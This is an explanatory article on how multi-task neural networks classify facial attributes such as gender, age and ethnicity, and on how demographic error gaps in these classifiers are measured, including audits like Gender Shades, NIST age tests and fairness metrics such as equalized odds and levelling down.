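# Multi-task learning and demographic bias in face attribute classification

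## How one network classifies several facial attributes and why it errs more for some groups

A face attribute classifier is a program that labels visible traits in a photograph of a face, such as whether the person is smiling, looks male or female, or falls in a certain age range. Companies and governments use these programs in photo search, video surveillance and online age checks. Many of them make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, such as women with dark skin. Developers often want several labels from the same photograph, and training one neural network to give all of them, called multi-task learning, takes less computation than training a separate network for each. Researchers have asked whether this shared training narrows the differences in error rates between groups, and how much accuracy is lost.

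### From photograph to label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The software finds the face, crops it and scales it to a fixed size; a crop of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. These go into a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide across the picture and respond to patterns. The first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger structures such as the corner of an eye or a wrinkle. The network turns the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. To detect a smile, a last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the person is smiling. If this number is above a threshold, usually 0.5, the program labels the face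 "smiling". For an attribute with several categories, the network gives one probability per category, and for age it can give a number of years.

Training sets the network's weights using photographs labeled with the right answers and a loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. For a yes-or-no attribute, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. If the network gives a smiling face a 0.9 probability of smiling, the loss is 0.11, but if it gives a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many thousands of images.

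### Shared layers, heads and the weighted loss

A network that learns one attribute in this way is called a single-task network. A multi-task network learns several attributes, and predicting each one is a task. All tasks use the same early and middle layers, called the shared layers. Each task also has its own small set of output layers, called its head, on top of the shared layers.

Networks can differ in where the shared part ends and the separate branches begin. Han, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation*, used a modified AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the shared part. On top of it they added a small two-layer branch for each kind of attribute, rather than one for each attribute, so ordered quantities such as age went through a different branch from unordered categories such as gender. Their network averaged 92.1 per cent accuracy over 40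 attributes.

Training needs a single number to minimise, and here there are several losses. The most common solution is to add them up. In the notation of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, with $\theta_{sh}$ for the weights in the shared layers and $\theta_t$ for those in the head of task $t$, the total loss is

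$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,L_t(\theta_{sh},\theta_t)$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on task $t$ and $w_t$ is its task weight. The task weight matters more than it may seem to, because losses come in different units. An age error of seven years next to a smile loss of 0.3 would swamp the sum if both had a weight of 1.

The formula also settles which task trains which part of the network. The head of task $k$ appears in only one term of the sum, so the gradient for that head comes from its own task alone. The shared layers appear in every term:

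$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}=w_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \theta_k},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{sh}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_{sh}}$$

Suppose a network classifies smiling and gender, and for one parameter in its shared layers the smiling loss has a gradient of 0.4 and the gender loss a gradient of −0.3. With task weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum is 0.05, and the parameter hardly changes, although a larger change in either direction would reduce one of the losses. With task weights of 0.9 for smiling and 0.1 for gender, the sum is 0.33, and the parameter moves in the direction that reduces the smiling loss. The gender task does not directly change the smiling head, but it changes the features that the smiling head receives.

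Sharing can help for several reasons. A task with few labelled examples can use features already shaped by a task with many, and Wang and colleagues expect the largest benefit for such tasks and for hard ones. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, add an argument from regularization, which means anything that keeps a network from memorising its training images. Features that must serve several tasks are less likely to fit the quirks of one set of labels. Sharing also means storing and running only one model. But as the arithmetic above shows, when tasks pull a shared weight in opposite directions, at least one of them gets less of the change it needs than it would alone. Joint training regularly improves some tasks and harms others. None of these arguments is about demographic groups, and sharing can improve the average result on a task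 while widening the gap between women and men.

### Gender as a prediction and gender as a group

Gender, age and ethnicity enter this subject in two ways that are easy to confuse. (Papers variously write "race" or "ethnicity"; the word here is ethnicity, except where a dataset has its own label.)

A tester can check a network that predicts smiling for gender bias by comparing its error rates on photographs of women and men. Gender is then the protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups, and the network need not predict it. The difference between the two error rates is the group gap on the smiling task, which can be defined in several ways depending on which errors count. If the network predicts gender instead, gender is the task, and the tester may compare errors across ethnicities, across age bands, or between women and men. In the last case, gender is both the task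 and the protected attribute, and the gap is the difference between how often the network mislabels women and how often it mislabels men. In a multi-task network that predicts gender, age and ethnicity, each attribute is a task and can also define the groups for the other two.

Research in this area often uses two public datasets, CelebA and UTKFace. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of public figures, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Smiling", "Attractive" and "Male", but none for ethnicity. Wang and colleagues treat "Smiling" and "Attractive" as tasks with a known gender bias, and many other labels are also closely correlated with gender. UTKFace is smaller, with 23,708 photographs of people aged 0 to 116 and labels for age, gender and five ethnicity categories (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others). An algorithm estimated these labels and human annotators checked them. The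 gender split is close to even, at about ten men to nine women, while White faces are the largest ethnicity group.

### Where group gaps come from

The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. Training minimises the average error over all images, so a small group has little effect on the result. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, was 4.4 per cent darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent lighter-skinned men. A gender classifier that misclassified a third of those women and nobody else would still be 98.5 per cent accurate on such a collection.

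Darker skin tones are still scarce in widely used face datasets. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) estimated the skin tones in several of these datasets on a ten-step scale and found no significant presence of the five darkest steps in any of them, including FairFace and others built for fairness tests. The estimates came from a classifier, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

A less obvious cause of bias is correlation between attributes and a group, which adding more images of the same kind does not remove. Han and colleagues show that in CelebA, the label "5 o'clock shadow" correlates strongly with "Male", and "Heavy Makeup" with "Wear Lipstick". A network trained to classify gender from such images can get most of them right by relying on stubble and lipstick, but may then misclassify a woman without makeup. Tasks unrelated to gender can be affected too. If women in the training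 images smile more often than men, the network can learn to treat any feature typical of women's faces as evidence of a smile, and wrongly label women with neutral expressions as "smiling".

Image quality can also cause error rates to differ between groups. Default camera settings often expose light skin better than dark skin, and later processing cannot restore the detail lost in an underexposed face. If one group's photographs come from a studio and another's from a webcam, error rates can differ even if the network would do equally well on pictures of equal quality. This makes gaps hard to interpret, because they may come from the test images as well as the network.

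### What audits have found

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their share of women in parliament and their range of skin colour. They sorted the faces by skin type instead of ethnicity because skin colour varies widely within ethnic categories, and the categories differ between countries. A dermatologist decided the final labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The classifiers predicted gender, and the study grouped the faces by both gender and skin type, which gave four intersectional groups (groups that combine two or more protected attributes).

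| Error rate (%) | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for between 61 and roughly 72 per cent of the errors, depending on the program. The overall figures look respectable despite this disparity. Comparing skin types alone would not have shown that Face++ did about as well on darker men as on lighter men.

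The portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, where quality was consistent and both skin groups were present. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups, so differences in image quality do not explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru did not attribute the whole gap to skin colour either, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data, which none of them had described.

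The paper's definition of error rate does not match its figures, which later work reuses. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that are not. Microsoft's program misclassified no South African men, so under this definition its error rate for South African women would be zero, but the table shows a higher rate. The figures make sense if read as the share of each group that the program misclassified.

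According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up audit in 2019 found that the companies had responded by updating their products and had substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Other disparities remain. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested gender classification in Amazon's Rekognition service and found that accuracy was high overall but lower for Asian women whom the test classed as unattractive.

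In an early study of age estimation, *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models* (2020), Puc, Štruc and Grm of the University of Ljubljana took three ready-made networks, each trained to predict both age and gender, and measured their average age error by gender and ethnicity. On APPA-REAL, a set of 7,591 photographs, the average error was 7.01 years for men and 7.89 for women. On UTKFace the averages were nearly equal, at 8.52 for men and 8.55 for women, because two opposite gaps roughly cancelled out. The error was higher for White women than for White men (9.63 years against 8.49), but much higher for Asian men than for Asian women (11.60 against 8.58).

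The ethnicity results conflicted between the two datasets. Black faces had the largest errors of the three groups on APPA-REAL but smaller errors than White or Asian faces on UTKFace. Puc and colleagues suspect that differences in the photographs and labels explain the conflict. For instance, APPA-REAL has no "Indian" category, so its "Caucasian" group probably includes people who would be labeled Indian in UTKFace.

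The gender balance of the training data did not explain the gender gap either. On APPA-REAL, the gap was 1.3 years for the network trained on the nearly balanced UTKFace and 1.1 years for a network of the same design trained on a set with 14 men to every 10 women. All three networks were multi-task, and the study did not compare them with single-task networks, so it does not show whether sharing a network across tasks contributed to the gap.

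Commercial age estimators have become much more accurate since, and the gaps are still there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a standing test to which developers submit their programs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report that NIST keeps updating, covered 33 algorithms by August 2025, most of them from companies. One of its measures imitates a shop that waves through anyone who looks 25 or older. On photographs from immigration offices, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys. Those two groups differ somewhat in their mix of ages, but the pattern mostly holds among 17-year-olds alone. The algorithm from Regula, one of the best in the test, passed about 7 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 2 per cent of those born in Eastern Europe, and well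 under 1 per cent of the boys from either region. (NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.)

In February 2026, an algorithm from the company ROC had average errors in NIST's age estimation benchmark of 2.9 years for women born in West Africa and 2.5 years for men born there, the lowest of any entry for either group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. By May, average errors and demographic disparities were both falling among the newest entries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the ranking of algorithms still changes with demographic group and image resolution.

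## How unequal treatment of groups is measured

Testers can measure unequal treatment in many ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two networks looks fairer. Audits of gender classifiers count mislabelled women and men, while NIST's shop test counts the teenagers an age estimator wrongly accepts as old enough. All of these measures use the network's answers on photographs it did not see in training. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that a large network makes almost no errors for any group on its training photographs, so the gaps there are close to zero however large they are on new photographs.

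### Accuracy and two error rates

Consider a network that detects smiles and a protected attribute that divides people into groups A and B. The test set contains 500 smiling and 500 non-smiling faces from each group. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of smiling faces that the network labels "smiling". The false positive rate is the share of non-smiling faces that it labels "smiling". Suppose the results are as follows.

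| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| Share labelled "smiling" | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

In group A the network gets 475 smiling faces and 475 others right, which makes 950 out of 1,000. In group B it gets 425 and 450 right, or 875. With $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the network's label and $G$ for the person's group, the accuracy gap is

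$$|P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=A)-P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=B)|=0.95-0.875=0.075$$

Worst-group accuracy is simply the lowest accuracy of any group, here 0.875.

The accuracy gap is easy to understand, but it can miss unequal treatment. If half the faces in each group were smiling, and the true and false positive rates were 0.95 and 0.15 in group A and 0.85 and 0.05 in group B, both groups would have an accuracy of 0.90. Yet the network would label unsmiling faces as smiling three times as often in group A and miss real smiles three times as often in group B. The gap also depends on the mix of test photographs. If group B's rates were instead 0.85 and 0.10, reducing its smiling faces from 500 to 200 out of 1,000 would raise its accuracy from 0.875 to 0.89 without any change to the network.

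### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

Demographic parity requires the network to give the positive label to the same share of every group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes it in a form that works for any number of groups, by comparing each one with the whole population:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=g)=P(\hat Y=1)\quad\text{for every group } g$$

In the example, the network labels 500 faces in group A and 475 in group B as smiling, so the demographic parity gap is 0.025. The gap is this small because the smiles the network misses in group B are partly offset by the non-smiling faces it labels as smiling. Some papers instead use the ratio of the two shares, called disparate impact. The ratio here is 0.95, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign in employment law (the "four-fifths rule").

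Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a network could identify smiles correctly in group A, pick faces at random in group B, and still satisfy the measure if it labelled the same share of each group as smiling. Second, a network that makes no errors cannot satisfy it when the true label is more common in one group. If a test has equal numbers of women and men, and 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men are smiling, an error-free network has a gap of 0.20. Closing that gap would require mislabelling at least a tenth of the photographs. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) rejects the measure for face attributes for this reason.

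Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that compare only people with the same true label. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=B)$$

Equalized odds requires this and equal false positive rates as well. A perfect network always satisfies both. The equal opportunity gap in the example is 0.10. For equalized odds there are two gaps to combine, and Roy and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning*, add them up, as do Zietlow and colleagues:

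$$|\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B|+|\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B|=0.10+0.05=0.15$$

For the same network, a paper would report 0.10 if it used the larger of the two gaps and 0.075 if it used their mean.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. Wang and colleagues measure equal opportunity by the gap in false positive rates, which is 0.05 here, rather than the gap in true positive rates, which is 0.10. They note that the original definition used true positive rates, but that both versions are common. Which gap is which depends on the answer that counts as positive. If the task were "not smiling", every missed smile would become a false positive, and the gap of 0.10 would be the false positive gap. Hardt and colleagues had loans and college places in mind, where one outcome is clearly better and equal opportunity protects the people who deserve it. Neither answer is better when the task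 is to detect a smile, so *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* argues for equalized odds, which covers both kinds of error.

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) defines equalized odds in the standard way, but its formula for it is the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' accuracies. For the example, this is 0.08. The formula measures the accuracy gap on a logarithmic scale, so it would give zero for the network above that detected nonexistent smiles in one group and missed real ones in the other.

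These rates also depend on the decision threshold. A gap between groups that appears when the network labels a face as smiling at a probability of 0.5 or higher may shrink or reverse at a threshold of 0.7. Equalized odds hold at every threshold only if, among people with the same true label, the predicted probabilities have the same distribution in both groups.

All of these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. CelebA's "Attractive" label records its annotators' taste, and a network that reproduced the labels perfectly, including any prejudice in them, would have an equalized odds violation of zero. The measures also cannot identify the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical rates.

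### Levelling down

Suppose the developer of the smile network cannot improve it for group B, and instead reverses some of its answers for group A at random. The developer changes about 11 per cent of the "smiling" answers to "not smiling", and about 6 per cent of the "not smiling" answers to "smiling". Group A's true positive rate falls to 0.85 and its false positive rate rises to 0.10, both equal to group B's. The table compares this with two other ways to reach equality.

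| | Original | Group A worsened | Group B improved | Coin toss for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds violation | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
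| Worst-group accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.9125 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The change adds 75 errors per 1,000 photographs for group A without reducing errors for group B. On every gap measure, this result scores as well as raising group B's accuracy to group A's level, and so would assigning labels by coin toss.

A well-known method from Hardt and colleagues finds the most accurate correction that satisfies equalized odds when a developer has only the network's yes-or-no answers and each person's group. Applied to these numbers, it gives the same worsened version of group A. Random changes to group B's answers can only add errors, so equality requires lowering group A's accuracy. A developer who also has the probabilities behind the answers can set a different threshold for each group, and may do better.

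Narrowing a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group is called levelling down, a term from moral philosophy. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise it when the loss helps no one else, but accept that helping one group can require a loss for another. Their main complaint is that when researchers report only the difference between groups, equality becomes the only value that counts. A medical system that misses more cancers in the better-served group then scores as an improvement, even if the other group gains nothing. They think levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, and that researchers in the field do not collect the evidence needed to justify it.

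One proposal is to set a minimum rate for every group rather than limit the difference between groups. Suppose the floor for the true positive rate is 0.90, and a smile classifier meets it for group A but not for group B. The developer can then meet the requirement only by finding more of group B's smiles. However, somebody has to choose the floor, and differences above it, such as 0.99 against 0.90, no longer count. A classifier can also meet a floor on the true positive rate alone by labelling every face "smiling".

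Zietlow and colleagues recommend worst-group accuracy, after finding that many fairness methods for face attributes reduced accuracy even in the worst-served group. Levelling down does not improve this measure, which stays at 0.875 in the table when group A gets worse, but the measure also doesn't show group A's loss. It is safest to report each group's true and false positive rates, because readers who know the share of positives can calculate the other measures from them. Some newer measures count only how far the other groups fall short of the best one. *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses such a measure in training.

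### When the network predicts the protected attribute

The definitions so far assume that the task differs from the protected attribute. Most of them don't work when the task is to predict gender and the groups are women and men. Let $\hat Y=1$ mean "female". A perfect classifier gives this label to all the women and none of the men, so its demographic parity gap is 1, the largest possible. To satisfy demographic parity, a classifier would have to label women and men "female" at the same rate, which would make it useless for predicting gender.

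Equalized odds cannot be computed when gender is both the label being predicted and the attribute that defines the groups. The true positive rate for men would be the share of men with the true label "female" whom the network labels "female". There are no such men, so the rate is zero divided by zero. The false positive rate for women is also undefined, because no women have the true label "male".

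One measure of unequal treatment is the difference in recall between the classes, that is, between the share of women the network labels "female" and the share of men it labels "male". *Gender Shades* made this comparison, if its error rates are read as shares of each group. The difference is useful, but it depends heavily on the threshold. Requiring more certainty before labeling a face "female" lowers recall for women and raises it for men, so a developer can often close the gap without improving the network.

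The other option is to keep gender as the task and compare groups defined by another attribute. Bahiru and colleagues trained copies of the same gender classifier on different face collections and measured recall by ethnicity. The copy trained on UTKFace correctly classified 83.0 per cent of White women and 80.1 per cent of White men, but 55.0 per cent of Black women and 92.5 per cent of Black men. East Asian faces showed the opposite imbalance, with 88.2 per cent for women and 70.1 per cent for men. The network was therefore biased towards "male" for Black faces and "female" for East Asian faces, and no single threshold could correct both. Comparing women with men across the whole test would have mixed these two errors.

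Demographic parity across ethnicities is hard to interpret in gender classification. Bahiru and colleagues report a disparate impact of 0.751 for Black faces compared with White ones, below the 0.8 threshold. But even a perfect gender classifier would fall below that threshold if women made up a much smaller share of the Black faces in the test set than of the White ones.

### Many groups and few photographs

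With two groups there is one gap. With five ethnicities there are ten pairs, and a tester needs a single number for the spread. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the formulas in use and added the variance, which they had not found anyone using for this purpose. If $M_k$ is the accuracy or recall in group $k$, $\bar M$ is the average over groups and $K$ is the number of groups, their list includes

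$$\max_k M_k-\min_k M_k,\qquad \frac{\max_k M_k}{\min_k M_k},\qquad \frac1K\sum_k|M_k-\bar M|,\qquad \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k(M_k-\bar M)^2$$

The first two measures depend only on the best and worst groups, while the mean deviation and the variance use all the groups. The table gives these measures for the recall for women across five ethnicities in the study by Bahiru and colleagues, who assembled the BalancedFace collection to have more equal group sizes.

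| Recall for women | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.830 | 0.785 |
| Black | 0.550 | 0.721 |
| East Asian | 0.882 | 0.810 |
| Indian | 0.760 | 0.773 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.865 | 0.790 |
| Average of the five groups | 0.777 | 0.776 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.332 | 0.089 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| Mean deviation | 0.098 | 0.023 |
| Variance | 0.018 | 0.001 |

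The averages are almost identical, but every measure of spread falls sharply. Three of the five groups of women have lower recall in the second column, a loss that none of the spread measures shows. (The study split each collection into its own training and test photographs, so part of the difference may come from the pictures. The two Asian rows need extra caution, because UTKFace's own labels have a single Asian category.)

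A shortage of photographs limits audits of intersectional groups. Bahiru and colleagues counted 189 combinations of age band, ethnicity and gender, and even a large test set has few faces in many of them. Rates for a particular label are calculated from only some of those faces. In CelebA, according to Roy and Ntoutsi, three photographs of women have the label "Mustache", so one error would change the true positive rate for women by about 33 percentage points. They dropped attributes with too few examples in either group, leaving 17 of the 40 as tasks when gender was the protected attribute.

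Small groups make the results uncertain and also increase the measured spread. If a network is exactly 90 per cent accurate for each of ten groups and is tested on 50 photographs per group, chance alone will put some groups above 90 per cent and others below, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The expected difference between the best and the worst group is then about 13 points, although the true difference is zero. With 5,000 photographs per group, the expected difference would be a little over 1 point.

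For the variance, Lum and colleagues give the size of the error exactly:

$$E[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard error in group $k$. A tester can estimate the last term and subtract it. Uncertainty intervals need a further correction because they are usually computed by repeatedly sampling the test set with replacement, which adds more sampling noise. On a US census dataset, Lum and colleagues found that the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, which disappeared after the corrections.

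The number and size of groups can distort comparisons between attributes. A spread across 20 intersectional groups will tend to look larger than a gap between women and men, even when the network is no less fair, because the groups are smaller and more numerous. Leaving out the small groups avoids the statistical problem but excludes the people an audit may most need to cover. For example, *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) gives no separate result for transgender people because its test set had only 42 photographs of 26 transgender people.

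### Several classes, and age in years

Ethnicity and age band have more than two possible answers. The usual solution is to take one class at a time against all the rest. For class $k$ and group $g$,

$$\text{TPR}_{g,k}=P(\hat Y=k\mid Y=k,G=g),\qquad \text{FPR}_{g,k}=P(\hat Y=k\mid Y\neq k,G=g)$$

If the task is to predict UTKFace's five ethnicity categories and the protected attribute is gender, there are five gaps in true positive rates and five in false positive rates. Hu and colleagues keep the classes separate in their measure because an average could hide a large gap in one class. *FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark for computer vision, also compares groups class by class but uses only recall, partly because false positives do not always belong to a group. For example, when a program detects a person where there is none, the false positive has no gender. In face classification, every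 false positive involves a real face, so this objection carries less weight. If the groups are also ethnicities, the same problem arises as with the gender classifier, and only recall per class is left.

For age in years there are no true or false positives. The simplest measure is error parity, which compares the average absolute error in each group:

$$\left|E\big[|Y-\hat Y|\,\big|\,G=A\big]-E\big[|Y-\hat Y|\,\big|\,G=B\big]\right|$$

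*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* reports an average error of 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, a gap of 0.31 years.

The average absolute error does not show whether an age estimator guesses too high or too low. If an estimator adds three years to everybody in group A and subtracts three from everybody in group B, both groups have the same average absolute error. But a shop that used it to ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25 would let a 22-year-old from group A through and stop a 27-year-old from group B. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) therefore reports the signed average error for each ethnicity alongside the absolute one. A group with more old people can also have a larger average error even if the estimator treats everyone of the same age alike. On MORPH II, a collection of face photographs with known ages,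 the study's estimator had fairly stable errors between 30 and 50 and much larger ones above 55. The study also compared ethnicity and gender together, and found larger errors for women than for men in every ethnicity except Asian.

Hu and colleagues list other measures for numerical predictions. One requires the distribution of predicted ages to be the same in every group. This is demographic parity applied to numbers, and it has the same flaw when the groups really differ in age. Another splits people at a chosen age and compares the groups' average predictions for people on the same side. A tester can also sort the predictions into age bands and apply equalized odds to each band, but with ten-year bands, predicting 31 for a 29-year-old counts as an error while predicting 39 for a 31-year-old does not.

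If an estimate will be used to make a decision, the error rates of that decision are more informative than any of these measures. In the national ID study, a doubtful estimate sends a resident to manual review. Residents experience that review, not a gap of 0.3 years, so the study recommends auditing how often women and men are sent to review, especially at the check for people aged 60 and over.

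### Many tasks at once

A multi-task network with $T$ tasks has $T$ error rates and $T$ group gaps, or 80 numbers for the 40 attributes of CelebA. Averaging the errors and the gaps gives two numbers, but tasks with large values then dominate. Wang and colleagues divide each task's figure by that of a single-task network with the same design, and average afterwards. With $S$ marking the single-task network, their average relative fairness gap (ARFG) and average relative error (ARE) are

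$$\text{ARFG}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{gap}_t}{\text{gap}_t^{S}},\qquad \text{ARE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{error}_t}{\text{error}_t^{S}}$$

The gap between groups is the difference in their false positive rates. An average below 1 means the multi-task network has smaller gaps, or fewer errors, than the single-task networks by this measure. Two hypothetical models illustrate the second formula.

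| | Task 1 error | Task 2 error | Plain average | ARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task networks | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.975 |

Model A halves the error on task 2, which gives (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Model B cuts the error on task 1 by 5%, which gives (0.95 + 1) / 2 = 0.975. Model A is better according to the table and the arithmetic, but the paper's text calls Model B better because it swaps the two names when describing these improvements.

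Whether Model A is better depends on how much each error matters. On 1,000 photographs, each model makes 20 fewer errors than the single-task networks. The relative measure counts a cut from 40 errors to 20 as ten times as large as a cut from 400 to 380. That is reasonable if the tasks are equally important and errors get harder to remove as fewer remain, but wrong if every mislabelled face does the same harm.

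Dividing by the single-task baseline causes a more serious problem for group gaps, because that baseline can be close to zero. In Wang and colleagues' own CelebA experiment, with gender as the protected attribute, the single-task networks had a gap of 0.2716 on "Attractive" and 0.0145 on "Smiling". If a multi-task network doubled the "Smiling" gap to 0.029, an increase of less than 1.5 percentage points, the ratio for that task would be 2. To bring the average ratio for the two tasks back to 1, the network would have to eliminate the 27-point gap on "Attractive". Sampling noise that hardly matters for the larger gap can also change the smaller one by a large fraction, and the ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero.

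The baseline also differs between papers. Wang and colleagues divide by the scores of single-task networks trained for accuracy alone. Roy and Ntoutsi say they follow the same approach, but their single-task networks were trained for fairness as well as accuracy. They also replace the false positive gap with the equalized odds violation, and error with accuracy. Using accuracy makes differences look smaller, since an improvement from 96 to 98 per cent accuracy gives a ratio of 1.02 in their measure and 0.5 in Wang and colleagues'.

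The choice of baseline can reverse a result. If, on the same measure, an ordinary single-task network has a gap of 0.20, a single-task network trained for fairness has 0.05, and a multi-task network has 0.10, then the ratio for the multi-task network is 0.5 against the ordinary baseline and 2 against the fair one. On CelebA, with gender or age as the protected attribute, Roy and Ntoutsi report relative violations between 1.51 and 2.72 for the four multi-task methods they compared. Those figures do not mean that sharing a network made the gaps larger than in ordinary single-task networks, and they are not comparable with the ratios in Wang and colleagues' paper.

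## The 2018 network for gender, age and ethnicity, and the balancing of its tasks

Das, Dantcheva and Bremond (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Gender, Age and Ethnicity Classification*, presented multi-task learning as a remedy for demographic bias. They trained one convolutional network to predict gender, age and ethnicity, and adjusted the three task weights during training instead of fixing them beforehand. They tested it on UTKFace and on the photographs of the 2018 Bias Estimation in Face Analytics (BEFA) challenge, in which it took first place. (Their abbreviation for the network, MTCNN, also names an unrelated program from 2016 that finds faces in photographs. Many researchers use that program to crop faces before classifying them.)

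The paper's abstract calls the results promising but gives no error rates by group and no comparison with single-task networks, so it doesn't show whether the network narrowed the gaps between groups, as the title and the prize suggest. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey, lists the network among methods for reducing bias but describes it only as a multi-task network with a "dynamic joint loss", without giving a measured reduction. How strongly the prize supports a claim of reduced bias depends on what the challenge scored.

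### What the challenge measured

The challenge was part of a workshop at the European Conference on Computer Vision in Munich. Its organisers thought high scores on public face datasets had misled researchers, because those datasets contain too few people of some ages and ethnicities. They planned a set of fewer than 50,000 photographs with equal numbers across age group, gender, ethnicity, pose and image resolution. The set was for testing only, and teams could train on any other photographs. The organisers released the images in July 2018 and gave teams a month to return a gender, an age group and an ethnicity for each image, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. Gender, age and ethnicity were therefore the tasks, and together with pose and resolution they also defined the groups.

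The organisers said they would evaluate the predictions across all intersections of the five factors, such as low-resolution photographs of older Asian women. Their call for entries did not say how they would combine the results for so many groups into a single ranking, and none of the three papers in the workshop's proceedings, *Bias Estimation in Face Analytics* (2018), reports on the challenge as a whole. The ranking may have rewarded accuracy, small gaps between groups or some mixture, so first place is weak evidence that the network's gaps were small.

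A balanced test set gives some protection against demographic bias even if classifiers are compared only on average accuracy. Suppose one gender classifier is 98 per cent accurate for group A and 70 per cent for group B, and another is 90 per cent accurate for both. On a test set with nine faces from group A for each one from group B, the first classifier averages 95.2 per cent and ranks higher. On a balanced set it averages 84 per cent and ranks lower. But if its accuracy for group B rose to 84 per cent, it would average 91 per cent on the balanced set and rank higher again, despite a gap of 14 points between the groups.

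*FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020) describes a later competition in face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The competition evaluated entries on an unbalanced test set for both accuracy and bias, with gender and skin colour as the protected attributes.

### Setting task weights by difficulty

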